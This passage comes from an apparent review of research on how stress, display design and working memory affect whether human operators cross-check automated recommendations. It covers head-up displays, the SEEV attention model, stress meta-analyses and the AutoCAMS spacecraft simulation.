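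Gable and Harmon-Jones proposed in 2008 that attention narrows as the urge to approach or avoid something gets stronger, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. In their best-known experiment, people who had seen pictures of desserts attended more narrowly than people who had seen pictures of rocks. Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues (2025), in *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*, point out that the original participants rated how pleasant the pictures were, but not how strongly they wanted what was in them. The photographs may also have differed visually, since a dessert is often a single object and rocks come in groups.

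Goodhew and colleagues committed to their method in advance and repeated the comparison with new pictures. Their participants rated the desserts as more pleasant and more motivating, but the breadth of their attention did not change. Breadth was also unrelated to each person's own ratings and to whether a picture showed one object or many. Goodhew and colleagues list other recent null results, but they also credit a 2014 study by Liu and colleagues that controlled for pleasantness and still found narrowing. Since Orehek used similar measures of breadth and similarly mild manipulations, the null result from Goodhew and colleagues is a reason for caution about those eight studies too. It is much less relevant to fear, because pictures of desserts don't frighten people.

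Storbeck, Dayboch and Wylie (2018), in *Fear and Happiness, but Not Sadness, Motivate Attentional Flexibility*, did try to induce fear. In their first experiment, 83 students saw 31 happy, sad or threatening pictures, then had to report two digits shown for 120 milliseconds among 23 letters. Two marks showed beforehand where the digits would probably be, and were right on 80% of trials. On the remaining trials, one digit appeared between the marked positions and the second on the far side of the grid.

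All three groups reported about 96% of the digits in the marked positions. For the far position, the fearful group reported 63%, the happy group 57% and the sad group 41%, averaged across the horizontal and vertical arrangements. Fear was therefore associated with better use of an unlikely location, the opposite of what Hockey's account of noise would predict. When Storbeck and colleagues removed the distracting letters, the difference disappeared. They concluded that fear makes people less able to suppress irrelevant locations, and so better able to detect a threat from an unexpected direction.

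A third experiment added a neutral group and replicated the result, but the study is a weak test of Easterbrook's claim. In the first experiment, mean ratings of emotional arousal on a six-point scale were 3.3 for the fearful students, 3.2 for the happy students and 3.6 for the sad students. If arousal did not differ, the experiment can show that fear and sadness affect attention differently, but not that high arousal broadens it. The students also did the task after the frightening pictures had gone, so their situation was not much like working under threat.

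### The size of the effect and real danger

No single figure describes how much stress narrows attention, because the experiments measure different things. Booth's estimate of 0.9 standard deviations comes from one small study, and published effects from small studies tend to be too large. In 1982 Michael Eysenck reviewed experiments in which people did two tasks at once and, by Spencer's account, found that well over half agreed with the narrowing hypothesis. That is a higher share than Fennell's 19 out of 52, perhaps because a second task gives people something to neglect. But such a count ignores sample size, and null results are less likely to be published.

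Reviews of stress and mental control also give less support for narrowing than the Stroop experiments do. A 2016 meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas found that acute stress on average made people worse at ignoring distracting information, though better at holding back a response. Booth cites Stroop studies in which stress did not reduce interference, and others in which people who reported more anxiety showed more interference. Shields, Rivers and colleagues (2019), in *Mild acute stress improves response speed without impairing accuracy or interference control*, found faster responses in two selective attention tasks with no loss of selectivity, but faster responses alone are not evidence of narrowing. On balance, stress probably reduces the use of low-priority cues when people already have a clear main task, but the effect is too unreliable to predict what one person will miss.

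Real danger could narrow attention more strongly. Weltman and Egstrom reported narrowing in novice divers in 1966, and the sham dive frightened people because they thought it was real. Most laboratory threats are milder, and the volunteers are usually students, who have not practised what to do in an emergency.

Evidence from crimes involves real fear, but researchers have less control over other conditions. Witnesses to a robbery may remember the gun and not the robber's face. This apparent narrowing could reflect either salience or priority, because a gun is conspicuous and unusual as well as highly relevant to staying alive. Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, criticise oversimplified claims about how narrowed attention affects what victims remember. The details that matter most to investigators may not have mattered most to the victim at the time, who may have been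 looking for the door rather than at the attacker's face.

Laboratory and real threats also differ in what people can do about them. Booth's students could not stop the next loud tone by doing well at the Stroop task. A pilot with a fire warning can use the engine instruments to diagnose it correctly and so reduce the danger. The pilot is more like Cornsweet's participants, who used the outer light more under threat because it was useful. So whether a frightened pilot looks at the instruments may depend on whether he or she still thinks there is something to find out.

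## Can a display capture attention without any stress?

A pilot can neglect the instruments even when calm. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) reviewed how this happens and defined attentional tunneling as staying on one display, task or explanation for longer than is justified, given the consequences of neglecting the others. Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016) quote the full definition in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*. It covers attention to "a particular channel of information, diagnostic hypothesis, or task goal". A channel is a source of information, such as a screen, a radio or the view through a window.

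Whether someone has looked at a display for too long depends on the expected loss from neglecting everything else, which is the chance that something will happen elsewhere multiplied by the harm of missing it. Suppose a ship's officer could save five minutes of sailing by studying the radar for one more minute. The chance that a small boat will appear ahead during that minute is one in 10,000, and hitting it would be as bad as losing 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks. The expected loss from not looking out is two minutes, less than the five saved, so the extra minute at the radar is worthwhile. In a busy harbour, where the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 20 minutes, and an officer who stays at the radar is tunneling.

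By this definition, the officer in the harbour is tunneling and the officer at sea is not, whether or not a boat appears. But researchers rarely know the chances and harms involved, so they usually infer tunneling from missed events. Begault and colleagues, for example, had people memorise sequences on a touchpad while listening for an aircraft's call sign. Only the memory task earned a score and approving sounds, and the researchers counted a drop in detected call signs as tunneling. Someone who neglects an unrewarded task may be dividing attention sensibly, though.

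Easterbrook attributed attentional narrowing to arousal, and narrowing sometimes helps performance. Tunneling, by contrast, can have any cause and is by definition a misallocation of attention. A frightened nurse who stops noticing a visitor's conversation has narrowed attention but is not tunneling. A relaxed analyst who studies every part of a complicated chart while an alarm rings is tunneling, despite using many cues. Wickens lists four conditions that produce tunneling: the location of a head-up display, compelling three-dimensional displays, dealing with a fault, and complacency about automation. Of these, only dealing with a fault is an obvious source of stress.

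A person can also tunnel on an explanation while looking at many instruments. Suppose software in a chemical plant attributes a falling pressure reading to a faulty sensor. The operator might look at a dozen other gauges and blame every odd value on another bad sensor. An eye tracker would record a thorough search. In the earlier formula for accepting wrong recommendations, tunneling on the software's panel lowers *c*, the chance of a cross-check, while tunneling on its explanation raises *d*, the chance of accepting the recommendation after checking. Most of the experiments study displays, so they mainly concern *c*.

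### Head-up and synthetic-vision displays

A head-up display shows flight data on a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can read the speed and altitude while facing the runway. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, tested one with eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator. The pilots flew 18 approaches with the head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. When an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots never saw the obstacle when using the head-up display. At a typical landing speed of 140 knots, a plane travels about 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

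The obstacle was roughly where the pilots were already facing, so a shrunken field of view does not easily explain the result. Stress does not explain it well either, because the pilots flew in bad weather with both displays. They also flew more accurately with the head-up display, which suggests that the symbols held their attention partly because they were useful. But the experiment was very small, and two misses among eight pilots are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 3% and 65%. Fischer and colleagues also reported no statistical test of the difference.

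*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft moving onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. Some of the studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path or tunnel for the pilot to follow. The table gives the percentage of events pilots missed with and without each display.

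| Display and type of event | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display, events outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display, events inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| Head-up display, first surprise of the experiment | 37% | 48% |
| Head-up display, later surprises | 40% | 28% |
| Highway in the sky, first surprise, outside the aircraft | 55% | 33% |

Pilots with a head-up display were significantly more likely to miss events outside the aircraft and to miss later surprises. They were less likely to miss the first surprise, when pilots had least reason to expect anything, but that difference was not significant. Wickens and colleagues suspect that this is because several of the studies without a head-up display used a highway in the sky, which draws the eyes down into the cockpit. That is plausible, but it also shows the weakness of pooling studies,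 since the pilots with and without a given display were often in different studies, with different events and simulators.

The highway display had the largest effect, 22 percentage points. In 2009, Wickens and Alexander reviewed related experiments on synthetic-vision displays, which show a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead. According to Wickens and colleagues, pilots in those experiments missed hazards often enough to cause concern, and missed them more often when a compelling three-dimensional display drew their attention into the cockpit.

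The same kind of display can also free attention. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), had 40 pilots fly three curved approaches in a simulator, half with a tunnel to follow and half with written headings and altitudes. On the last approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction. Of the pilots with the tunnel, 60% later reported noticing the change, compared with 20% of the others. The pilots with the tunnel also strayed from the route by an average of 15 metres, compared with 203 metres for the others. Presumably the tunnel made flying so easy that they had time to look at the map.

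The storm appeared on a map in the corner of the same display, whereas the events that pilots missed with the highway were outside the window. So the tunnel may help people notice things near it and make them miss things elsewhere. Iani and Wickens also warn that it is circular to call a display compelling because people keep looking at it, and then explain the looking by saying that the display is compelling. Easterbrook's "central" cues raised the same difficulty, and the remedy is again to specify in advance which feature makes a display compelling.

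### Cueing one target and missing another

A head-up display shows general flight data, but some displays point at a particular object, which makes them more like an automated recommendation. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight soldiers and eight civilians in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. The participants wore glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on the display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier.

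On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, but no arrow ever pointed to it. The experimenters told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else, and gave it a higher contrast with the background to make it stand out. Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, which had no arrow, and 53% of the time when it was near a tank, which had one. They found nearly all the tanks and soldiers.

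Participants missed the device even though it was salient and they had been told it was a priority. The arrow correctly pointed to a tank, but the harm came from what it left out, much as in an omission error. This happened even though the experimenters did nothing to frighten the participants.

But besides the arrow, the two conditions differed in what was next to the device, which was a tank in one and a soldier in the other. Each trial also ended as soon as the participant reported something, so people whom the arrow led quickly to the tank had no further chance to find the device once they reported the tank. Some of the 19-point difference may therefore come from ending the search early rather than from the arrow holding people's gaze. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, offer another explanation for the results of Yeh's experiments, that symbols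 laid over a scene clutter it and make small objects harder to see. If so, fainter symbols would help, but they would do little for someone who had stopped searching.

A later result suggests that cues make people miss unexpected targets more by drawing their attention than by cluttering the view. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel searched for camouflaged targets while piloting an unmanned aircraft, with cues that were right either always or 75% of the time. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that people found more unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. An unreliable cue clutters the view as much as a reliable one, but it gives people more reason to keep looking around.

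More recent experiments have found a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran one on a desktop screen, one in an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. Participants searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that never had a cue. In each experiment they missed the important target slightly more often when the routine one had a cue, but none of the differences was significant. In the combined data from 119 people, the estimated increase was about 4.5 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 10). Important targets were rare, so Warden may have missed a modest effect, but even the top of the interval is only about half of the 19 points in the 1998 experiment.

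The same participants were much more prone to follow a cue that pointed to the wrong object. Wrong cues raised their error rate by more than a standard deviation in all three experiments. A cue seems to influence whether people accept the object it marks more than whether they notice other objects.

### Missed alarms

Designers often use sound for urgent warnings because people can hear an alarm wherever they are looking. But people absorbed in a visual task sometimes fail to notice a clearly audible sound. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, and Begault and colleagues describe two laboratory studies of it. In 2011 Macdonald and Lavie found that people missed an unexpected sound more often when doing a harder visual search. Raveh and Lavie found much the same in 2015, even when people expected the sound.

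Both studies manipulated only one kind of workload, perceptual load, which is how much a task requires a person to see and distinguish. Lavie's research suggests that loading a person's memory, for instance with a string of digits, has the opposite effect and makes irrelevant things more distracting. So the finding does not show that busy people in general miss alarms.

The evidence from simulated flight is weaker. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay describe simulator experiments in which operators came into conflict with an automated system and became so absorbed in resolving the conflict that they neglected critical visual and auditory alarms. Such a conflict takes effort and could also be stressful. The experiments did not vary threat and workload separately, so they cannot show which of the two made operators miss the alarms. The laboratory studies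 at least establish that a demanding display is enough to capture attention without any threat.

### The SEEV model

Wickens and colleagues developed a model to predict where people look. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its additive form, the pull of a location on attention is

*A* = *sS* − *fF* + *xX* + *vV*

*S* is salience, how much the location stands out from its background. *F* is the effort of looking there, which in a cockpit depends on how far the eyes and head have to move. *X* is expectancy, how often the person expects something to change there. *V* is value, which Wickens and colleagues define as the priority of a task multiplied by the location's relevance to it. The lowercase letters are the weights on each term. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them, so a location where the person expects almost no change attracts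 little attention even if its value is high.

Suppose a pharmacist is reviewing a dose recommended by hospital software, and the independent evidence is the patient's latest kidney test. All the weights are 1, and the pharmacist gives the test a value of 5 and the recommendation a 4, because the test matters more. The recommendation has an expectancy of 3 and the test 2. When both appear side by side in plain type, each has a salience of 2 and an effort of 1. Brightening the recommendation raises its salience to 6, and moving the test to another program, several clicks away, raises its effort to 5. The original model covered eye and head movements, but clicks are a natural extension. Dividing each item's score by the total gives its rough share of looks.

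| Layout | Recommendation | Kidney test | Looks at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, both plain | 2 − 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 2 − 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 | 50% |
| Bright recommendation | 6 − 1 + 3 + 4 = 12 | 2 − 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 | 40% |
| Test several clicks away | 2 − 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 2 − 5 + 2 + 5 = 4 | 33% |
| Both changes | 6 − 1 + 3 + 4 = 12 | 2 − 5 + 2 + 5 = 4 | 25% |

If the pharmacist takes three independent looks before deciding, the chance that at least one lands on the test falls from 88% with the first layout to 58% with the last. This chance is *c* in the earlier formula. With *d* at 10%, the pharmacist would accept 21% of wrong recommendations with the first layout and 48% with the last, although the pharmacist's arousal and priorities do not change. The exact figures depend on invented scores, and real people do not look around at random, but making a competing item more noticeable or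 a check more effortful always reduces the check's share of looks.

Experiments support the effort term on a small scale. When Warden and colleagues moved search cues in a headset from the centre of view to about 15 degrees lower, people took 7.3 seconds to find their targets instead of 6.5. If glancing down slows people measurably, opening a second program probably slows them more.

Wickens and colleagues report that the model accounted for over 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in simulators of light aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They then extended it to predict missed events. A simulated eye makes two fixations a second, and the model counts an event as missed if the eye has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions from the pooled studies, every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rate, and four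 were within 7. The correlation was 0.73, but six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least that strong about one time in ten. The researchers concede that they chose 7.5 seconds mainly because it fitted earlier data.

More basically, the model assumes that operators notice whatever they look at. It therefore does not easily account for the pilots who faced the runway through a head-up display and did not see the obstacle. It can explain why an operator never opens the independent evidence, but not why someone would open it and fail to take it in.

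The formula has no separate term for stress. To predict what would happen if a pilot monitoring a traffic display also had to deal with an engine failure, Wickens and colleagues restricted the simulated pilot's field of view. The predicted rate of missing a surprising event outside rose from 52% to 83%. This increase follows from their assumption that an engine failure narrows attention, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

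A real engine failure would also change the cockpit itself. A warning light comes on, which raises salience. The engine readings start to change, which raises expectancy, and finding the fault becomes the most important task, which raises value. The model would therefore predict that even a calm pilot will look at the engine panel more and at everything else less. So an operator who stares at an alarm or a recommendation and misses other evidence is not necessarily stressed. To isolate the effect of stress, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same display, alarm and workload, threaten only some of them, and confirm that the threat made them stressed.

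## What does threat do to working memory and to the weighing of alternatives?

To compare a recommendation with a gauge, an operator has to remember the recommendation and know which reading would contradict it. This takes working memory, which holds and manipulates a limited amount of information for a few seconds. If acute stress reduces working memory, an operator could look at the right gauge and still fail to cross-check the recommendation, even when the display is well designed and their attention has not narrowed.

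### One check, step by step

Suppose a program in an intensive care unit reads a patient's pulse and blood pressure and recommends infusing fluid, on the assumption that the patient has lost blood. A failing heart can also lower blood pressure, in which case extra fluid could do harm. The program does not use the chest X-ray, which might show fluid in the lungs if the heart were failing. The table lists what a doctor must do to check the recommendation against the X-ray.

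| Step | What the doctor does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the recommendation and the reason for it | Holding both in mind |
| 2 | Recalls that a failing heart could also explain the low pressure | Retrieving knowledge while holding the recommendation |
| 3 | Opens the X-ray in another program | Holding the recommendation and what to look for, and ignoring everything else on the screen |
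| 4 | Compares the X-ray with what blood loss would lead one to expect | Holding and comparing two pictures of the patient |
| 5 | If they conflict, gives up the first explanation and considers the second | Switching to a new way of seeing the problem |

A doctor who loses track during the first three steps never makes the comparison, which lowers *c*, the chance of a cross-check. A doctor who fails at the last two sees the contrary evidence but follows the program anyway, which raises *d*. Keeping the recommendation visible beside the X-ray would make steps 1 and 4 easier. Step 2 is harder to support because the screen doesn't show what is missing. Practice also helps, because a doctor who always looks at the X-ray before giving fluid needs much less working memory to do so.

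### How large the loss is

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined the results of 51 experiments, with 2,486 participants in total. They treated working memory, cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking) and inhibition separately. They divided inhibition into ignoring distracting information and holding back a habitual response.

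The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. A negative number means that people did worse under stress. The last column converts each estimate into the chance that a randomly chosen stressed person would outscore a randomly chosen unstressed one, which would be 50% if stress made no difference.

| Ability | Effect of stress | Chance that the stressed person does better |
|---|---|---|
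| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 44% |
| Working memory, high load | −0.30 | 42% |
| Working memory, lower load | −0.05 (not significant) | 49% |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | 42% |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 44% |
| Holding back a response | +0.30 | 58% |

These effects are small. Suppose that 80% of calm people have enough working memory available to complete a particular check. The first effect, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations in everyone's score, would reduce that to 74%. With *d* at 10%, people would accept 33% of wrong recommendations instead of 28%. The calculation assumes that working memory alone determines whether people complete the check, so it probably overstates the effect of a loss this small.

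The loss was concentrated in tasks with a high memory load, such as deciding whether each item in a series matches the one three places earlier. It also grew with the severity of the stressor, on a scale from stressful videos to an hour as a mock prisoner of war. In the best-controlled studies with a high load, the estimated effect was −0.52. In the example, that would cut completed checks to 63% and raise acceptance of wrong recommendations to 44%. The doctor's single check is probably not a high load, but it could become one if the doctor were also keeping track of two other patients.

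Stress no longer appeared to impair men more than women once Shields and colleagues accounted for the fact that the best-controlled studies had tested more men.

The estimates for inhibition are less certain than the others. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that the meta-analysis had miscategorized many tasks. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories followed earlier research. The estimate for flexibility comes from only six studies and 280 people, and its 95% interval is −0.58 to −0.02.

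Single experiments also disagree so often because the effects are small. The 34 working-memory studies averaged about 40 participants. With two equal groups and a true effect of −0.20, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in ten.

### Later reviews and a test on pilots

*The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Memory and Cognitive Ability* (McManus, Talmi and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of social stressors, mostly the Trier test, that excludes pain and cold. Across 18 studies, stress had practically no effect on working memory (−0.03, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.12). It slightly impaired performance on other executive tasks, such as those requiring attention or flexibility (−0.26, eight studies). The published version, *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory*, kept both conclusions.

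McManus and colleagues suggest that physical stressors may impair working memory more than social ones. That is possible, but the two meta-analyses do not clearly conflict, since a true effect of about −0.10 would lie within both intervals. McManus and colleagues also removed four outlying studies from their working-memory analysis. Both reviews found a modest loss of flexibility. For the doctor, this suggests trouble at step 5, where the evidence is already on the screen and the hard part is abandoning the first explanation.

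Step 2 depends on long-term memory, and the evidence on that is also mixed. McManus and colleagues found five studies in which people learned something, later went through a social stressor and then tried to recall what they had learned. Recall was slightly worse on average (−0.23), but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Memory under pressure*, a more recent experiment with 111 people, recall did seem worse after the Trier test. Participants in such experiments usually recall material they learned a short time before, which is probably easier to disrupt than a doctor's knowledge of heart failure.

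Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, tested 42 young men with commercial pilot licences. Half of them faced a version of the Trier test in which a psychologist and a flight instructor questioned them about flying. The interview raised their average heart rate to 98 beats a minute, compared with 79 in the control group. All the pilots then watched a series of digits and judged whether each matched an earlier one.

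The stressed pilots did no worse at any level of difficulty. When the digit to match was the one just before, they did slightly better, with 95% correct against 92%. That advantage was not significant on a second measure of accuracy, and it appeared at only one of three levels, so it may well be due to chance. With 21 pilots in each group, the experiment was also unlikely to detect a loss of the size that Shields and colleagues estimated. The results do make a large loss unlikely, at least in pilots tested after their interviewers have left the room.

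### Timing, and threat during the task

Most of these experiments tested people after the stressful event had ended. Shields and colleagues found that the loss of working memory grew as the delay after the start of the stressor increased, which suggests that the first minutes of an emergency would be the least affected. However, *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing* (Geissler, Frings and Domes, 2025) describes two periods of impaired working memory, one in the first 10 minutes after acute stress and another after more than 25 minutes. The meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues fitted a straight line to the delay, so it would miss the first period.

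*The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of studies that tested people under threat of shock, concludes that threat impairs working memory but leaves planning intact. *Induced-anxiety differentially disrupts working memory in generalized anxiety disorder* found an exception when it compared 30 patients who had the disorder with 30 healthy people on memory tasks of increasing difficulty. Under threat, the healthy participants did worse when they had to match an item one or two places back, but better when it was three places back. The patients did worse at all three levels.

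The healthy participants showed the opposite of the pattern in the meta-analysis, where performance suffered most under high load. One possible reason is that a very demanding task leaves no spare attention for worrying about the shock. If so, a frightened person might do worse at an easy check than at a difficult one, but a single experiment is weak evidence for that.

### Stress chemistry in the prefrontal cortex

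The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten gave the best-known biological explanation in a 2009 review. Working memory depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Nerve cells there keep information available after it has gone from view by exciting one another, so they continue to fire without input from the eyes. Two chemical messengers, noradrenaline and dopamine, regulate how strongly these cells are connected.

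At moderate levels, noradrenaline acts mainly on receptors it binds to easily. This closes channels in the cell membrane near the connections, so signals pass well and the firing continues. Under stress, noradrenaline rises enough to act on a second type of receptor that it binds to less easily, and dopamine overstimulates its own receptors. The resulting chemical reactions inside the cell reopen the channels, so signals leak away, the connections weaken and the firing stops. Noradrenaline and dopamine also strengthen the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and regions that support habits. Behaviour then depends less on what a person is keeping in mind and more on what is conspicuous or well practised.

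In the hospital example, the doctor would open the second program and forget what the X-ray was supposed to settle. The recommendation would still be on the screen, so the doctor would not need to remember it. On Arnsten's account, stress should therefore impair the doctor's use of the independent evidence more than the use of the automated output, even if the doctor's gaze has not narrowed.

Much of the evidence comes from rats and monkeys. In animals, drugs that block the second type of noradrenaline receptor can prevent stress from impairing working memory, which is good evidence that the receptor contributes to the impairment. The evidence in people is less clear. Shields and colleagues cite one brain-imaging study in which stress reduced prefrontal activity during a memory task, and two in which stress increased it.

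Shields and colleagues also compared the effects of stress with those of swallowing cortisol. Cortisol impaired working memory at first and improved it after about an hour, while the impairment from stress grew with time. Larger rises in cortisol did not predict larger impairments. Cortisol alone therefore can't explain the effect of stress. Noradrenaline may also contribute, as may the immune signals that Shields and colleagues suggest as a cause of the later impairment.

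Another difficulty with this account is that moderate levels of noradrenaline and dopamine improve working memory and only high levels harm it. The account therefore fits both Liang's pilots, who did slightly better, and people who do worse. Without measuring how much of each chemical is present in the prefrontal cortex, nobody can predict which result a given fright will produce.

### Worry and effort

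In 2007, Michael Eysenck and colleagues proposed a cognitive rather than chemical explanation for the loss. Their attentional control theory holds that anxiety makes attention depend less on a person's goals and more on whatever is conspicuous or threatening. Worry also occupies working memory, so a pilot who is wondering whether the aircraft will burn has less capacity left for comparing temperatures.

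The theory separates effectiveness, which is how well people do a task, from efficiency, which is how well they do it for the effort and time they spend. Anxious people can often compensate by trying harder, so anxiety should harm efficiency more than effectiveness. Suppose a calm pilot needs 20 seconds to check a warning and a worried one needs 30. Only the calm pilot would finish if they had 25 seconds, but both would finish if they had 40, and a count of errors would then show no effect of stress.

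This could explain why experiments that score accuracy often find little effect. Motivation also matters, because people compensate only if they think the task is worth the effort. A doctor who believes the program is almost always right has little reason to work harder at checking it.

The theory is easier to test than Arnsten's in one respect, since researchers can measure time and effort as well as errors. But Eysenck and colleagues developed it largely by comparing people who are generally anxious with people who are less so, and these groups differ in other ways too. The healthy participants who did better under threat on the hardest memory task fit the idea of compensation fairly well. However, the theory doesn't require effort to more than make up for anxiety, and this improvement was not an obvious prediction.

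### Choosing before seeing every option

In 1987, Giora Keinan published an experiment that recorded whether people look for evidence, which memory tests do not measure. In it, 101 undergraduates solved multiple-choice problems on a computer, calling up the possible answers one at a time. Some expected electric shocks that they could avoid by performing well, others expected shocks that they could not control, and a third group faced no threat. Nobody had a time limit.

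Both groups threatened with shocks were significantly more likely to answer before they had seen all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the shocks made no difference. This goes against the expectation that people will search carefully if doing so reduces the danger, and against Arnsten's emphasis on loss of control as what makes stress harmful.

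Among experiments on stress and thinking, Keinan's is one of the closest to a skipped cross-check. People could request the missing information with a keypress, and the computer recorded whether they did. Because there was no time limit, the result also separates the effect of threat from that of time pressure, which most studies of stressed decisions do not. In the terms used earlier, Keinan measured something like *c* directly and found that threat lowered it.

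The resemblance is limited because Keinan's students had no recommendation to accept or reject, and the alternatives they left unseen were rival answers, whereas a cross-check looks for evidence about one answer. Ignoring the other answers does no harm if the one already found is plainly right. The students' scanning was correlated with their accuracy, so stopping early may have caused errors, but students who were less able or less interested could have both scanned and answered badly.

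It is also unclear whether the threat reduced anyone's capacity. If answering quickly ended the session sooner, a student afraid of shocks had a good reason to hurry. Pilots and doctors may similarly want to get a frightening decision over with. That would also make them check less, but freeing up their working memory would not solve the problem.

Later reviews have mentioned incomplete search mainly as a possible explanation. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* reports that a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty found significant effects of stress only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. The meta-analysts suggested that stressed people might be deciding unsystematically, without considering every option, but also that stress might make immediate rewards more attractive.

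### Stress and a 40-second limit

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, used a harder problem and recorded where people looked. The 42 participants, mostly students, went through the Trier test on one day and a harmless version of it on another, on average four days apart. They then spent about an hour on 72 problems. In each, they saw eight items with weights and values and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination was worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. They earned money for correct answers.

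Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, which is useful in so small an experiment. But the main analysis covered only the 27 participants whose cortisol had clearly risen. Among them, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the cortisol response, or a little over one extra mistake in 72 problems. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Acute stress impairs performance in a computationally hard cognitive task* (2024), the corresponding effect among all participants was not significant. Doroc (2026), in *Stressed and rushed?*, summarizes the result as little or no effect of stress alone.

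Doroc and colleagues found a larger effect on the problems for which people used the full 40 seconds, about 36% of the total. On these, the same rise in cortisol went with a fall of 4.5 points in accuracy. On the others, the fall was 0.7 points and not significant. Stressed participants did worst when they ran out of time on problems that had a suitable combination. They were right on 57% of these, and guessing would have given 50%.

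Doroc and colleagues had not planned this analysis and tested the time-outs only after noticing them. They also did not vary the time limit, so which problems counted as rushed depended partly on the participants, and people tend to run out of time on the problems they find hardest. The types of problem that timed out did not differ significantly between the two days, which helps, but this is still weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned short and long limits. Doroc says replications are under way.

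The pattern fits attentional control theory. Higher cortisol went with slightly more time-outs, as one would expect if people were working less efficiently, and accuracy fell only where extra time could no longer make up for the inefficiency. However, the experiment is mostly about the aftermath of stress, since the participants were no longer facing the panel. Their cortisol stayed high throughout the hour, but their negative feelings had returned to the control level by the end, and their pupils were wider than on the control day only during the first dozen problems.

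The gaze records show no sign that stressed participants narrowed their attention to fewer cues. On the stressful day, they looked at slightly more of the items, and each look was slightly shorter. Both differences were tiny, about a tenth of an item and four thousandths of a second, and only the one in items remained in the more careful statistical models. Only 30 people had usable recordings, and these results were sensitive to which session came first.

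Keinan's students, by contrast, viewed fewer alternatives under threat. They had to call up each alternative, while Doroc's participants had everything in front of them. Stress may discourage people from fetching information more than it stops them from glancing at what is already in view. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would matter for cross-checking, which often involves opening another program or walking to another instrument.

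Stressed participants who ran out of time also answered "no" more often. Doroc and colleagues interpret this as either pessimism or a rule of answering "no" when one has not found a combination that works. If they were following such a rule, they were falling back on the answer that needed no further work. For someone reviewing an automated recommendation, that answer would usually be to accept it, whereas Doroc's participants defaulted to rejecting and had no computer advising them.

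## Why do calm operators stop checking an automated aid?

People also follow wrong recommendations when they are not threatened or hurried. The most detailed evidence on how calm people check, and how their checks go wrong, comes from a simulated spacecraft.

### AutoCAMS and its log of clicks

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause, choose the right repair from a menu and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays red. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute throughout and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

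An automated aid displays a diagnosis when the alarm comes on. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm or contradict it are normally hidden. Clicking on one reveals it for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. Checking therefore takes a deliberate act, as it does for a pharmacist who has to open another program.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used two main measures of checking. Verification time is the number of seconds between the alarm and the first repair order. Verification sampling is the percentage of the necessary readings that the person opens in that time, so someone who opens three of four scores 75%. The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to tell whether each diagnosis was right. The simplest faults needed two readings and others three or four, while the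 hardest also required two test adjustments to the system.

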